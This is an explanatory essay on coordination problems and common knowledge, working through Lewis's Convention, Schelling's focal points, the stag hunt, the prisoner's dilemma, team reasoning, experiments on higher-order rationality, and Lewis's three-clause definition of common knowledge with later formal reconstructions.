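# Common knowledge and expectations about expectations in coordination and cooperation

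## Coordination problems and the expectations they depend on

A coordination problem is a situation with two or more stable outcomes, in which each person wants to act a certain way only if enough others do. Drivers face one in choosing a side of the road, and traders face one in deciding what to accept as money. Nobody can make such a choice from their own preferences alone, because the best choice depends on what the others will do, and the others are in the same position. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied what people must know or expect about each other for coordination to succeed. Their central concept is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on through every level.

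### Two people who want to meet

Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet in town this afternoon but can't contact each other, and neither cares much where they meet. The philosopher David Lewis began his 1969 book *Convention* with this case. Each does best by going wherever the other will go. Suppose they could meet at the station, the museum or the market, and that meeting is worth 1 to each of them and failing to meet is worth 0.

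If Ann and Ben both go to the station, neither could have done better by going elsewhere while the other still went there. Their choices form an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), the mathematician John Nash gave a general definition of an equilibrium point as a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy earns its player the highest expected payoff available against all the others. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, since everyone might be better off if several people changed course together.

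The museum and the market are equilibria too. Even if Ann knows that Ben wants to meet her, is sensible and sees the situation just as she does, she can't work out where he will go, because each of the three places is the right one for him if he expects her there. Lewis thought the task of coordinating was "more or less trivial" when people's interests largely agree and only one equilibrium serves them, but understanding the situation is not enough when there are several.

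The coordination problem remains even if some places are better than others. Lewis varied the example so that meeting was worth 1.5 to each person at one place, 1.2 at another and 1 at the third. Meeting at any of the three is still an equilibrium, and if Ann is confident that Ben is going to the worst place, she should go there too.

People often manage to coordinate even when they cannot communicate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had no prior understanding and could not communicate. An absolute majority chose Grand Central Station, and when he asked them to pick a time as well, nearly all chose noon. He called his sample unscientific and suspected that respondents chose the station because they were in New Haven, Connecticut. The payoffs do not favour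 Grand Central over other meeting places, so it is the correct answer only because enough people give it. Schelling called an answer on which expectations converge in this way a focal point.

People coordinate much more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. In another of Schelling's tests, people had to pick a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

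### The stag hunt

If Ann and Ben guess wrong, they lose an afternoon, wherever they went. In many other coordination problems, one choice is safe and the other is risky. The standard example comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755, in which a group of hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, and any one of them might run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) reduced the story to two hunters and assigned payoffs. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

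| Ann's choice | Ben cooperates | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (hunt stag) | 4 | 0 |
| Hold back (hunt hare) | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are Ann's payoffs, and Ben's are the same with the names swapped. Game theorists call this kind of game a "stag hunt". Joint cooperation is stable and best for everyone, but cooperating alone is worse than holding back.

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, because a hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would get 0 instead of 3. Hunters who are all hunting hare may agree that hunting stag together would be better, but each still has good reason not to switch first.

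Let *p* be the probability Ann gives to Ben's cooperating. If she cooperates, she gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4*p*. If she holds back, she gets 3 for certain. So cooperating is her best choice when 4*p* is at least 3, which means *p* is at least 3/4. This figure is her belief threshold, the lowest probability of the other's cooperating at which cooperating is one's own best choice. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, expects 2 from hunting stag and does better hunting hare. As Skyrms put it, rational players can reach the better equilibrium, but they need a measure of trust to do so.

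The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the hare were worth only 2, even odds would be enough. In one of Lewis's examples, a successful joint effort yields 3 and a lone attempt loses 26, so a person should take part only if the chance that the other will is better than 9 in 10. Lewis treated the required confidence as a measure of how hard it is to coordinate on a given equilibrium, because weak expectations are easier to produce than strong ones. He also warned that payoffs are only rough indications of how strongly people prefer one thing to another, so the 3/4, though exact in the model, would be an estimate in a real case.

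Coordination is also harder when it depends on more people. Suppose the hunt needs everyone, the payoffs stay the same, and each of the other hunters independently turns up with the same probability. With one partner, a probability of 75% is enough, but with ten, each must be about 97% likely to come for the chance that they all come to reach 75%. Lewis imagined a millionaire who promises to divide his fortune equally among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but who keeps whatever he receives if even one does not. Every man would gain enormously if they all paid, but Lewis said he would keep his $10.

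### The prisoner's dilemma

In the stag hunt, enough confidence in the other person makes cooperation the sensible choice. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which it never does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two researchers named Flood and Dresher ran an experiment in early 1950 in which a pair of their colleagues played a game of this form a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences, to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the usual version each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. Skyrms used these payoffs:

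| Ann's choice | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. When she gives probability *p* to Ben's cooperating, her expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from cooperating and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*, even if she is certain that Ben will cooperate. No belief about Ben's choice makes cooperation her best reply, so this game has no belief threshold.

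Joint defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though both players prefer the 3 they would each get from joint cooperation to the 2 they each get. A game with only one equilibrium is not a coordination problem. A hunter in the stag hunt may go after hare only because he doubts that the other will hunt stag, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma may defect even when certain that the other will cooperate.

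For the same reason, talking helps more in a coordination problem than in a prisoner's dilemma. Lewis held that people with a coordination problem don't need binding promises. They need only declare what they now intend to do, even if each remains free to change plans, because anyone the others believe will then want to do what they expect. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Ben announces that he will cooperate and Ann believes him, she still gains by defecting. A promise could help if breaking it had bad enough consequences, but those consequences would change the payoffs, so Ann and Ben would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

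Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposed that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability of 0.6 that the same two people will play another. He allowed them only two strategies. One was to always defect, and the other, which he called Trigger, was to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect from that point on. Over the whole series, two Trigger players expect payoffs of 7.5 each and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When the strategies meet, the Trigger player expects 4 and the defector 7. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a player should choose Trigger if the chance that the other has chosen it is at least 2/3. Real people have many more than two strategies, and if another round is less likely than not, constant defection is the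 better choice even against Trigger. Still, the example shows why not every failure to cooperate should be called a prisoner's dilemma. As Skyrms saw it, the prospect of future dealings replaced the problem of cooperation, rather than solving it, with another problem in which beliefs about the other person matter again.

It isn't always obvious which game people are playing. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume described two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Lewis thought their problem was to keep the same rhythm. Skyrms thought it was whether to row at all, since the man who rows while the other rests does worst. In a later lecture, *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) varied the oars and the payoffs. If the men sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone sends the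 boat in circles, and they are in a stag hunt. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each wants to row whatever the other does, and cooperation is easy. If there is no dinner and rowing is unpleasant enough, each may prefer to rest whatever the other does, even though both would rather row together than drift.

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

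In the stag hunt, the outcome depends a great deal on what each person can expect of the other, and that depends partly on what each knows about the other's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose teacher is going to be late. Every student has found this out privately, so as far as each can tell, she may be the only one who knows. The fact is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone in the group knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. Then one student says aloud that the teacher will be late again. Nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but the fact becomes common knowledge: each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on.

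The difference can decide what people do. Suppose Ann and Ben have each come across fresh deer tracks while out alone, and that a hunter who has seen no tracks will always hunt hare. Both know that there is a deer nearby, but Ann doesn't know whether Ben has seen the tracks, and puts the chance at one half. Even if he would certainly join her after seeing them, hunting the deer would be worth only 2 to her, and the hare is worth 3. Ben reasons in the same way about Ann. So both hunt hare, although each knows enough about the deer for a successful hunt. If they had found the tracks together, neither would have doubted that the other knew about the deer. They might still both have hunted hare, since that remains an equilibrium.

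### A short history

Hume came close to the idea of common knowledge around 1740. He wrote that rowers in a boat, like neighbours who leave each other's property alone, act on a sense of common interest that is "mutually express'd" and "known to both", and that each does his part on the supposition that the other will do his. Little followed until 1960, when Schelling took up the subject with his meeting puzzles and argued that game theory, which had concentrated on conflict, should give coordination an equal place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report.

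Lewis's *Convention* followed in 1969 with the first full philosophical analysis. Lewis wanted to answer W. V. Quine, who had doubted that language could rest on convention, since people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. Lewis replied that conventions can grow out of expectations without any agreement. He credited Schelling with the materials for this answer and Hume with a similar theory. He traced common knowledge to a shared state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe each level of that knowledge. The game theorist Robert Aumann independently defined common knowledge in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), in terms of the states of the world that each person's information leaves open. His four-page paper does not cite Lewis. He introduced it "with some diffidence" because he thought the mathematics trivial once the framework was in place.

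## How expectations about expectations form an endless regress

Suppose Ann and Ben find the deer tracks together but have to take up separate posts before they can discuss what to do. Each knows that there is a deer nearby and that the other knows it too. Each also knows the payoffs and trusts the other to do whatever has the higher expected payoff. Ann still has to decide whether to hunt stag, which makes sense only if she thinks there is at least a 3/4 chance that Ben will do the same. To work out whether he will, she has to think about what he expects her to do.

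### Four orders of expectation

Lewis described this kind of thinking as replicating another person's reasoning. Ann imagines having Ben's preferences and information, and works out what she would choose. She knows what he wants and believes he is sensible, but his choice also depends on how likely he thinks she is to cooperate. To find that out, she has to replicate his attempt to replicate her reasoning. She does all this without communicating with Ben, and he may be doing the same.

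Let *a* stand for "Ann cooperates" and *b* for "Ben cooperates". Let A(*x*) mean that Ann gives *x* a probability of at least 3/4, and let B(*x*) mean the same for Ben. If a hunter cooperates even when they give the other's cooperation a probability of exactly 3/4, then Ann cooperates if and only if A(*b*) is true, and Ben cooperates if and only if B(*a*) is true. In the table, "expects" means "gives a probability of at least 3/4".

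| Order | Ann cooperates if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| First | she expects Ben to cooperate | A(*b*) |
| Second | she expects Ben to expect her to cooperate | A(B(*a*)) |
| Third | she expects Ben to expect her to expect him to cooperate | A(B(A(*b*))) |
| Fourth | she expects Ben to expect her to expect him to expect her to cooperate | A(B(A(B(*a*)))) |

Each line follows from the one above it by substitution. Ann believes that Ben will cooperate exactly when B(*a*) is true, so she can replace *b* in the first line with B(*a*), which gives the second. She also believes that Ben knows she will cooperate exactly when A(*b*) is true, so she can replace *a* in the second line with A(*b*), which gives the third. Repeating these substitutions gives a fifth line, a sixth, and so on without end.

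Every substitution requires another assumption about rationality, which here means choosing whatever one expects to be best. The first line requires only that Ann is rational. To reach the second, she must also believe that Ben is rational. To reach the third, she must believe that Ben believes she is rational, and to reach the fourth, she must believe that he believes that she believes that he is rational.

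### Why the regress does not pick an outcome

Considering more orders of expectations does not tell Ann what to do. As long as the assumptions about rationality hold, the four conditions are equivalent, so if she doesn't know whether the first is true, she also doesn't know whether the fourth is true.

Suppose Ann is certain that Ben will hunt stag, certain that he is certain she will, and so on without end. Every line of the table is then true, and she should hunt stag. Suppose instead that she is certain he will hunt hare, certain that he is certain she will, and so on. Every line is then false, and she should hunt hare. In either case, if Ben's expectations match hers, both turn out to be right. The reasoning does rule out some combinations of expectations. For example, Ann can't consistently be sure that Ben is rational, that he will hunt stag, and that he expects her to hunt hare. But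 the reasoning only makes her expectations consistent with each other, and they can be consistent with either outcome.

The fact that players are rational doesn't imply that they will choose the better equilibrium. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) shows why, using a simple game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose H or L. They get 2 each if both choose H, 1 each if both choose L, and nothing if their choices differ. Choosing H seems obviously right, and virtually everyone does so in experiments. Yet Ann has a reason to choose H only if she has a reason to expect Ben to choose it, and Ben has a reason to choose H only if he can expect Ann to. Gold and Colman call this a vicious circle.

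Ann cannot escape the circle by assuming that Ben is equally likely to choose H or L. On that assumption, H is worth 1 to her on average and L only 1/2, so she should choose H. But if this is a good argument, Ben can anticipate it and choose H for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Caring about each other would not help either. Ann and Ben always get the same payoff in Hi-Lo, so the value of each outcome stays the same however much weight each gives to the other's share.

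Even talking may not help the hunters. Gold and Colman describe Aumann's argument about a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs: each hunter gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare, but if they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who intends to hunt hare now does better if the other hunts stag, perhaps because there is less competition for the hare. He would therefore say "I'll hunt stag" whatever he meant to do, so the other hunter learns nothing from hearing it. This problem doesn't arise with Skyrms's payoffs, because a hare hunter gets 3 either way and gains nothing by misleading the other.

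### Focal points

If the payoffs don't determine which option people choose, something else about the situation has to. Schelling's best-known illustration is a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says they have a good chance of finding each other, because each is likely to think of a place so obvious that it must be obvious to both. He thought each had to do more than predict where the other would go, since the wife will go wherever she predicts her husband will predict she will go. The husband has to ask what he would do if he were his wife, wondering what she would do if she were him, wondering what he would do if he were her, and so on.

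A focal point works because it is the same answer at every level of expectation. If both of them love coffee, and each knows this about the other, the coffee bar is where he would go, where he expects her to go, and where he expects her to expect him to go. The toy department might be her favourite place in the shop, but it is no use as a meeting place if he doesn't know this.

Two people might coordinate without thinking about each other, only because they have the same tastes. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) tested this by comparing what people picked when they were free to give any answer with what they picked when they had to match a partner. If shared taste explained everything, the two groups would answer alike, but those who had to match agreed with each other considerably more, and sometimes settled on a different answer from the one that free choosers liked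 best.

Someone who can name any number may pick a lucky one, but someone who has to match a stranger could guess which lucky number is most popular, which takes one more order of expectation. She could also look for a rule that singles out one number, such as "choose the first", even if few people would name that number when free to name any.

### Gilbert's objection

Focal points clearly help people coordinate, but they may not give anyone a reason to act. Gilbert (1989) argued in *Rationality and Salience* that they don't. She called an option salient if it stands out from the others in a way that is entirely out in the open. In her example, a kidnapper holds two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with red, blue, yellow and purple buttons. If they press the same colour, they both go free, and otherwise they both die. Shortly before they must choose, both hear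 a radio report about a president's birthday party where the tablecloths, waiters' jackets and food are all red.

Red now stands out for both of them, and each knows that it does for the other. If they pressed buttons at random, they would match only one time in four, so they could do better if red's standing out gave them both a reason to press it. But Gilbert asked how Sally is supposed to get from "red stands out" to "I should press red". She should press red if Joe will, and when she replicates his reasoning, she finds that he should press red if she will. So neither can work out what the other will do from the fact that red stands out.

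In Gilbert's most striking variation, the radio announces that both prisoners have a phobia of red and will avoid it at any cost. Red would then stand out more than ever, but it would be the one colour neither should press. It is hard to see how standing out could be a reason for choosing something when what makes red stand out here is that nobody will choose it.

Gilbert also considered two defences of salience. Jane Heal had argued that choosing what stands out is the only way, or the most reliable way, for the two to coordinate. Gilbert replied that they would do equally well if both pressed blue, so each has just as good a reason to do that. David Gauthier had proposed that the players simplify their problem to two options: choose the salient colour or choose at random. If Joe presses red, Sally is certain to match him by pressing red but has only a one in four chance if she chooses at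 random. If Joe chooses at random, her chance is one in four either way. So pressing red is never worse than choosing at random and may be much better. But Sally has reason to see the problem this way only if she expects Joe to do so too, and she lacked that kind of expectation to begin with.

Gilbert's argument is convincing, though it depends on how little Sally and Joe know. They know that they are both rational and want to live, but nothing about how people usually behave in such situations. Gilbert accepted that people may be inclined to choose whatever stands out, and that someone who believes others are so inclined has a good reason to choose it too. Lewis had suggested that this belief could even be false, as long as each person thinks the others will choose the salient option as a last resort, when they have no better reason for choosing anything. Gilbert found this disturbing, because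 everyone would be acting on reasons while supposing that everyone else was acting on impulse. In either case, red is a sensible choice because of a belief about how people behave, and that belief doesn't follow from rationality alone.

### The reply from precedent

Past experience is one source of such beliefs. *Salience reasoning in coordination games* (Schönherr, 2021) gives the example of two friends who want to have lunch together at either McDonald's or Wendy's and have always gone to McDonald's. On Lewis's account, their past lunches give each friend a reason to expect the other at McDonald's. Each also has reason to think that the other draws similar conclusions from the past. So each can expect the other to expect him at McDonald's, and so on for as many orders of expectation as they care to consider. The regress still has no end, but the expectations at every order now favour McDonald's.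 Lewis's definition of common knowledge generalises this pattern.

Precedent can't explain how people coordinate the first time, because they have no earlier case to follow. Zachník (2021) treats how they manage this as the key question about coordination, and the usual answer is salience.

Schönherr thinks there is a deeper problem. Suppose I learn that you expect me at Wendy's this time. I should go there, however often we have met at McDonald's, because you will act on that expectation. Schönherr argues that precedent is just as irrelevant when your expectation agrees with it. Once I know where you expect me to go, I can predict where you will go from that alone, and our past lunches no longer count as evidence about you. But if I may not rely on the past, then you, who reason as I do, may not rely on it either, so I have no grounds for thinking that you expect me at McDonald's. Schönherr's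 solution is that people can use precedent as long as they have not yet formed any view about what the other expects.

Schönherr is right about the case where the two conflict. When they agree, his argument is less persuasive, because the past lunches are my only reason to think you expect me at McDonald's. He replies that it doesn't matter where my belief about your expectation came from. But it seems to matter here, because if I found out that you had forgotten those lunches, I would have to give up the belief.

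### Asking "what should we do?"

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach took a different approach, called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks what "we" want and how to play her part in getting it, whereas a player ordinarily asks what she herself wants and how to get it given what she expects the other to do. Team reasoners both choose H in Hi-Lo and both hunt stag in the stag hunt, because those combinations are best for the pair.

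*Approaching Collectivity Collectively* recounts Sugden's example of two footballers. One must pass the ball left or right, and the other must run left or right to receive it. The chance of a goal is 10% if both choose left, 11% if both choose right, and zero if they choose differently. Any footballer can see that both should choose right. A team reasoner reaches that conclusion immediately, but an individual who asks only what is best given the other's choice can't reach it.

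Team reasoning can also help Sally and Joe, even though no colour is better for them than any other, because they can compare rules instead. If both follow the rule "press whatever stands out", they go free every time, whereas pressing at random frees them one time in four.

Experiments suggest that people reason this way more in some games than in others. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, gave people games with three equilibria, two with the same structure and one odd one out. To see why the odd one out can be best for a team, suppose that it pays each player 9 and the other two pay 10. Players who can't tell the two better options apart will match only half the time when they aim for them, for an average of 5. Faillo and colleagues found that people were more inclined to reason as a team when the best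 option for the team gave the players more equal payoffs than the others, and less inclined when, as in this example, it paid less than the others.

Team reasoning does not get rid of expectations altogether. Gold and Colman's solution to the stag hunt assumes common knowledge that both hunters reason as a team. Bacharach developed a version of the theory for players who are unsure of this, and a simple calculation shows why the doubt matters. Suppose that each hunter independently reasons as a team member with probability *w*, and otherwise hunts hare. Together they get 8 if both hunt stag, 3 if only one does, and 6 if neither does. If team reasoners hunt stag, the pair's average total is

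8*w*² + 6*w*(1 − *w*) + 6(1 − *w*)² = 6 + 8*w*² − 6*w*.

If team reasoners hunt hare, the total is always 6. Hunting stag is therefore better for the team only when *w* is more than 3/4, the threshold Ann started with.

It is also unclear why Ann should think of herself and Ben as a team. Gold and Colman conclude that attempts to show that rationality requires this face large and probably insuperable problems, and they think moral reasons are more promising. Someone who accepts team reasoning also accepts much more than a way of choosing between equilibria, because it recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With Skyrms's payoffs, the two players get 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 4 if both do.

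### How many orders people actually use

In theory the regress is endless, but people stop at some point. In the 1990s the economist Rosemarie Nagel studied where they stop, using a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever is closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and if they have worked that out too, it is about 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, so the reasoning leads to a single answer, unlike in the stag hunt. Nagel found that few people reasoned nearly that far the first time they played. Many of their guesses fitted one or two steps of reasoning, so a player who chose 0 would usually have lost.

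We can't tell from a guess of 22 whether someone assumed that others were rational or just had a hunch about the average. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) describes an experiment designed to measure beliefs about rationality more directly. Four players, whom we can call A, B, C and D, were arranged in a ring, and each player's payoff depended on their own choice and one neighbour's. A had a choice that was best whatever anyone else did. B's payoff depended on A's choice, so B could find the best choice by assuming that A was rational. C's payoff depended on B's choice, so C had to assume that A and B were both rational and that B knew A was. D had to reason one step further.

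Kneeland's subjects each made eight choices, one from every position in two such rings. The two rings differed only in the payoffs of the player with the obvious best choice. Someone three places away from that player should respond to the change only if they think more than two steps ahead. Kneeland used subjects' responses to estimate how many steps ahead each one reasoned.

| What a subject's choices implied | Share of subjects | Line of Ann's table this would support |
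|---|---|---|
| Is rational | 93% | First |
| Also believes that others are rational | 71% | Second |
| Also holds second-order beliefs that others are rational | 44% | Third |
| Also holds at least third-order beliefs that others are rational | 22% | Fourth |

Each row includes the people in the rows below it. By subtraction, 22% of the subjects were rational but did not count on others to be, and another 27% counted on others to be rational but did not count on them to expect the same of others. Fewer than half could have justified the third line of Ann's table, and only about a fifth the fourth.

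These percentages don't represent a fixed limit on human reasoning. In *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn that the game itself may affect the order that an experimenter measures, and they devised a new class of ring games to deal with the problem. People may also stop because they doubt that others are rational enough, even though they could reason further themselves. Kneeland's data suggest that some of her subjects did this.

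Still, nobody can keep track of very many orders. In experiments cited in Lederman's *Common Knowledge* (2017), people did essentially no better than chance at remembering reports of six nested attitudes (one person's belief about another's belief about a third person's wishes, and so on). But Ann may not need that many. If she and Ben hunted stag together last week, and she expects him to remember it as well as she does, she may well put the probability that he'll cooperate above 3/4 without ever considering a third order.

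## How Lewis's definition of common knowledge answers the regress

One shared experience can support expectations of every order at once. In an example adapted from Lewis, Ann and Ben are talking in the market, and Ben has to leave before they have finished. They agree to meet again at the same place tomorrow. Ann now expects Ben to come back, he expects her to expect this, and she expects him to expect her to expect it. They form these expectations without effort. Lewis asked what in such a situation justifies them all, and his answer became his definition of common knowledge.

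### Reason to believe, and indication

Lewis defined common knowledge in terms of what people have reason to believe, rather than what they know or even what they believe. A person has reason to believe whatever her evidence and standards of reasoning support, whether or not she has formed the belief. If Ann sees a bright flash and hears a loud bang, she has reason to believe there is a thunderstorm, even if she is too busy to think about the weather. Reasons to believe concern what a person would be justified in believing, so they are not mental states, as Vromen (2023) stresses in *Reasoning with reasons*.

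Lewis also defined what it means for one thing to be evidence of another for a particular person. In his definition, a state of affairs indicates something to her if having reason to believe that the state of affairs held would "thereby" give her reason to believe the other thing. Dark clouds indicate rain to Ann, for example. What they indicate depends on her background information and her inductive standards, which are her standards for drawing conclusions that go beyond the evidence. The same clouds might indicate nothing to someone who had never seen rain.

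Without the word "thereby", as Vromen points out, a state of affairs would indicate to Ann everything she already had reason to believe. For example, dark clouds would indicate to her that Paris is the capital of France.

### The three clauses

Let A be a state of affairs that really does hold, and let *x* be some further claim. On Lewis's definition, *x* is common knowledge in a group if some such A meets three conditions:

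1. Every member of the group has reason to believe that A holds.
2. To every member, A indicates that all the members have reason to believe that A holds.
3. To every member, A indicates that *x* is true.

Lewis called a state of affairs that meets these conditions a basis for common knowledge of *x*. Campigotto (2020), in *Frames, reasoning, and the emergence of conventions*, finds that Lewis's own version of the example satisfies the clauses. A is the agreement that Ann and Ben made face to face, and *x* is the claim that they will both return. Both of them saw and heard the agreement, so clause 1 holds. Anyone with reason to believe that two people made an agreement face to face has reason to believe that both of them noticed it, so clause 2 holds. People who agree to come back and finish their business usually do, so clause 3 holds.

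The agreement is public because it meets clause 2. Suppose instead that Ben had called out "same place tomorrow" as Ann walked off through the crowd, and that she heard him but he couldn't tell whether she had. Both would have reason to believe that he called out. But the call would not indicate to Ben that Ann had reason to believe this, so it would not be a basis for common knowledge.

### Deriving the levels

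Lewis used two rules to derive the levels of common knowledge from these clauses. He called one of them detachment: if Ann has reason to believe that the agreement took place, she has reason to believe whatever it indicates to her.

The other rule depends on shared standards. Suppose the agreement indicates to Ann both that Ben has reason to believe it took place and that some further claim is true. If she has reason to believe that he shares her inductive standards and background information, then the agreement also indicates to her that he has reason to believe the further claim. They needn't agree about everything, as long as their standards are close enough for the agreement to indicate the same things to both.

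In the table, M stands for "they will both return".

| Line | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agreement indicates M to Ann | Clause 3 |
| 2 | Ann has reason to believe M | Clause 1, line 1, detachment |
| 3 | The agreement indicates to Ann that Ben has reason to believe M | Clause 2, line 1, **shared standards** |
| 4 | Ann has reason to believe that Ben has reason to believe M | Clause 1, line 3, detachment |
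| 5 | The agreement indicates to Ann that Ben has reason to believe that she has reason to believe M | Clause 2, line 3 (for Ann herself), **shared standards** |
| 6 | Ann has reason to believe that Ben has reason to believe that she has reason to believe M | Clause 1, line 5, detachment |
| 7 | The agreement indicates to Ann that Ben has reason to believe that she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe M | Clause 2, line 5 (with Ann and Ben swapped in what it indicates), **shared standards** |
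| 8 | Ann has reason to believe that Ben has reason to believe that she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe M | Clause 1, line 7, detachment |

The even-numbered lines are the first four levels. The clauses apply to everyone, so every line also holds with the names changed. Line 5, for instance, uses a version of line 3 in which the agreement indicates to Ann that she herself has reason to believe M. Repeating the same two steps produces a fifth level, a sixth, and so on.

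In the stag hunt, Ann could not work out what Ben would do without first knowing what he expected of her, and that question led to another. Here the agreement supports the first level directly, and each later level follows from the agreement and the lines above it, so she doesn't need a higher level to reach a lower one. Lewis thought real situations were generally like this, since any ordinary situation that could justify a high-order expectation would justify the low-order ones directly. If Ann does think about several orders, each gives her a separate reason to go back to the market, and her choice has more support than it needs.

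### Why the infinity is harmless

Ann doesn't have to think through every level of the table, even though it could go on for ever. Lewis described the levels as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Similarly, someone who can add has reason to believe infinitely many sums, most of which she will never consider. If Ann had to actually hold a belief for every level, each would be a separate mental state, more complicated than the last, and nobody could hold them all.

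However, people act on their beliefs, not on reasons they have never noticed. Lewis therefore added that people who are rational enough come to believe what they have reason to believe. By "rational" he meant that they respond to their reasons, not that they maximise their payoffs. Each further level of belief requires more. Ann can reach the belief that they will both return by drawing a simple conclusion, but to believe that Ben believes it, she also needs reason to think that he has drawn that conclusion. Lewis thought that people rarely have expectations above about the fourth order, and few of Kneeland's subjects reasoned even that far.

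Lewis came to regret the term "common knowledge". In a footnote to a 1978 paper, he called it "unfortunate" because there is no assurance that what it describes will be knowledge, or even true. Suppose Ann falls ill overnight and can't return. The evening before, she and Ben each had reason to believe that both would return, that the other had reason to believe this, and so on through every level. They must actually have made the agreement, but what it indicates can turn out false. Some later writers prefer the more accurate phrase "common reason to believe".

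### What the clauses leave open

Lewis's definition explains where all the levels of expectation come from, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium people reach. Ann and Ben know where to meet only because their agreement included the place.

When they find deer tracks together, by contrast, their discovery is a basis for common knowledge that there is a deer nearby, but it need not indicate that either of them will hunt the deer. If they have always hunted stag after finding tracks, the discovery indicates to both that they will do so again, and the derivation gives them reason to believe this at every level. If they have always gone after hare, the same derivation gives them reason to believe at every level that they will hunt hare.

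The definition also doesn't answer Gilbert's objection to focal points. The two prisoners in her example can have common knowledge that red stands out, but this alone gives neither of them reason to believe that the other will press the red button.

The clauses also don't specify how strong a reason has to be, so Ann could have some reason to expect Ben to hunt stag without reaching her belief threshold.

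### The gap in Lewis's argument

Lines 3, 5 and 7 of the derivation depend on the rule about shared standards. Lewis introduced this rule with "therefore" but, as Vromen points out, never proved that it follows from his definition of indication. The rule has to count as a further assumption.

The rule combines two steps. Ann has to suppose that the agreement indicates to Ben whatever it indicates to her. She also has to apply detachment from his position, reasoning that he has reason to believe M because he has reason to believe that the agreement took place and it indicates M to him. The agreement itself must indicate this conclusion to her. If she had reason to believe it only on other grounds, she could not use it to derive the next level.

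Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, filled the gap by reconstructing the theory more formally. In their account, a person has reason to believe whatever follows within the logic of reasoning she accepts as her standard. This logic can start from her observations and can include inductive as well as deductive rules. A state of affairs indicates *x* to her if her logic lets her infer *x* from it. They then replaced Lewis's rule with two axioms. In the table, R(Ann, *x*) means that Ann has reason to believe *x*, and I(Ann, *x*) means that the state of affairs A indicates *x* to her.

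| Principle | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Lewis's rule about shared standards | If I(Ann, R(Ben, A)) and I(Ann, *x*), then I(Ann, R(Ben, *x*)) |
| Axiom about what A indicates to others | If I(Ann, *x*), then R(Ann, I(Ben, *x*)) |
| Axiom about reasoning on another's behalf | If I(Ann, R(Ben, A)) and R(Ann, I(Ben, *x*)), then I(Ann, R(Ben, *x*)) |

Lewis's rule follows from the two axioms together. Only the axiom about what A indicates to others assumes shared standards, and it has to hold just for M and the levels built on M, so Ann and Ben can disagree about everything else.

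Vromen objects to this account of reasons. A consistent logic can't support both a claim and its opposite, yet people often have reasons on both sides. President Nixon was a Quaker, which was a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which was a reason to think he wasn't. Vromen also notes that the account gives everyone reason to believe every logical truth. Lewis held that sufficiently rational people believe what they have reason to believe, so people should believe every logical truth that isn't too hard to work out, but it is doubtful that they do. Both objections are to what Cubitt and Sugden mean by a reason, and their derivation is still valid.

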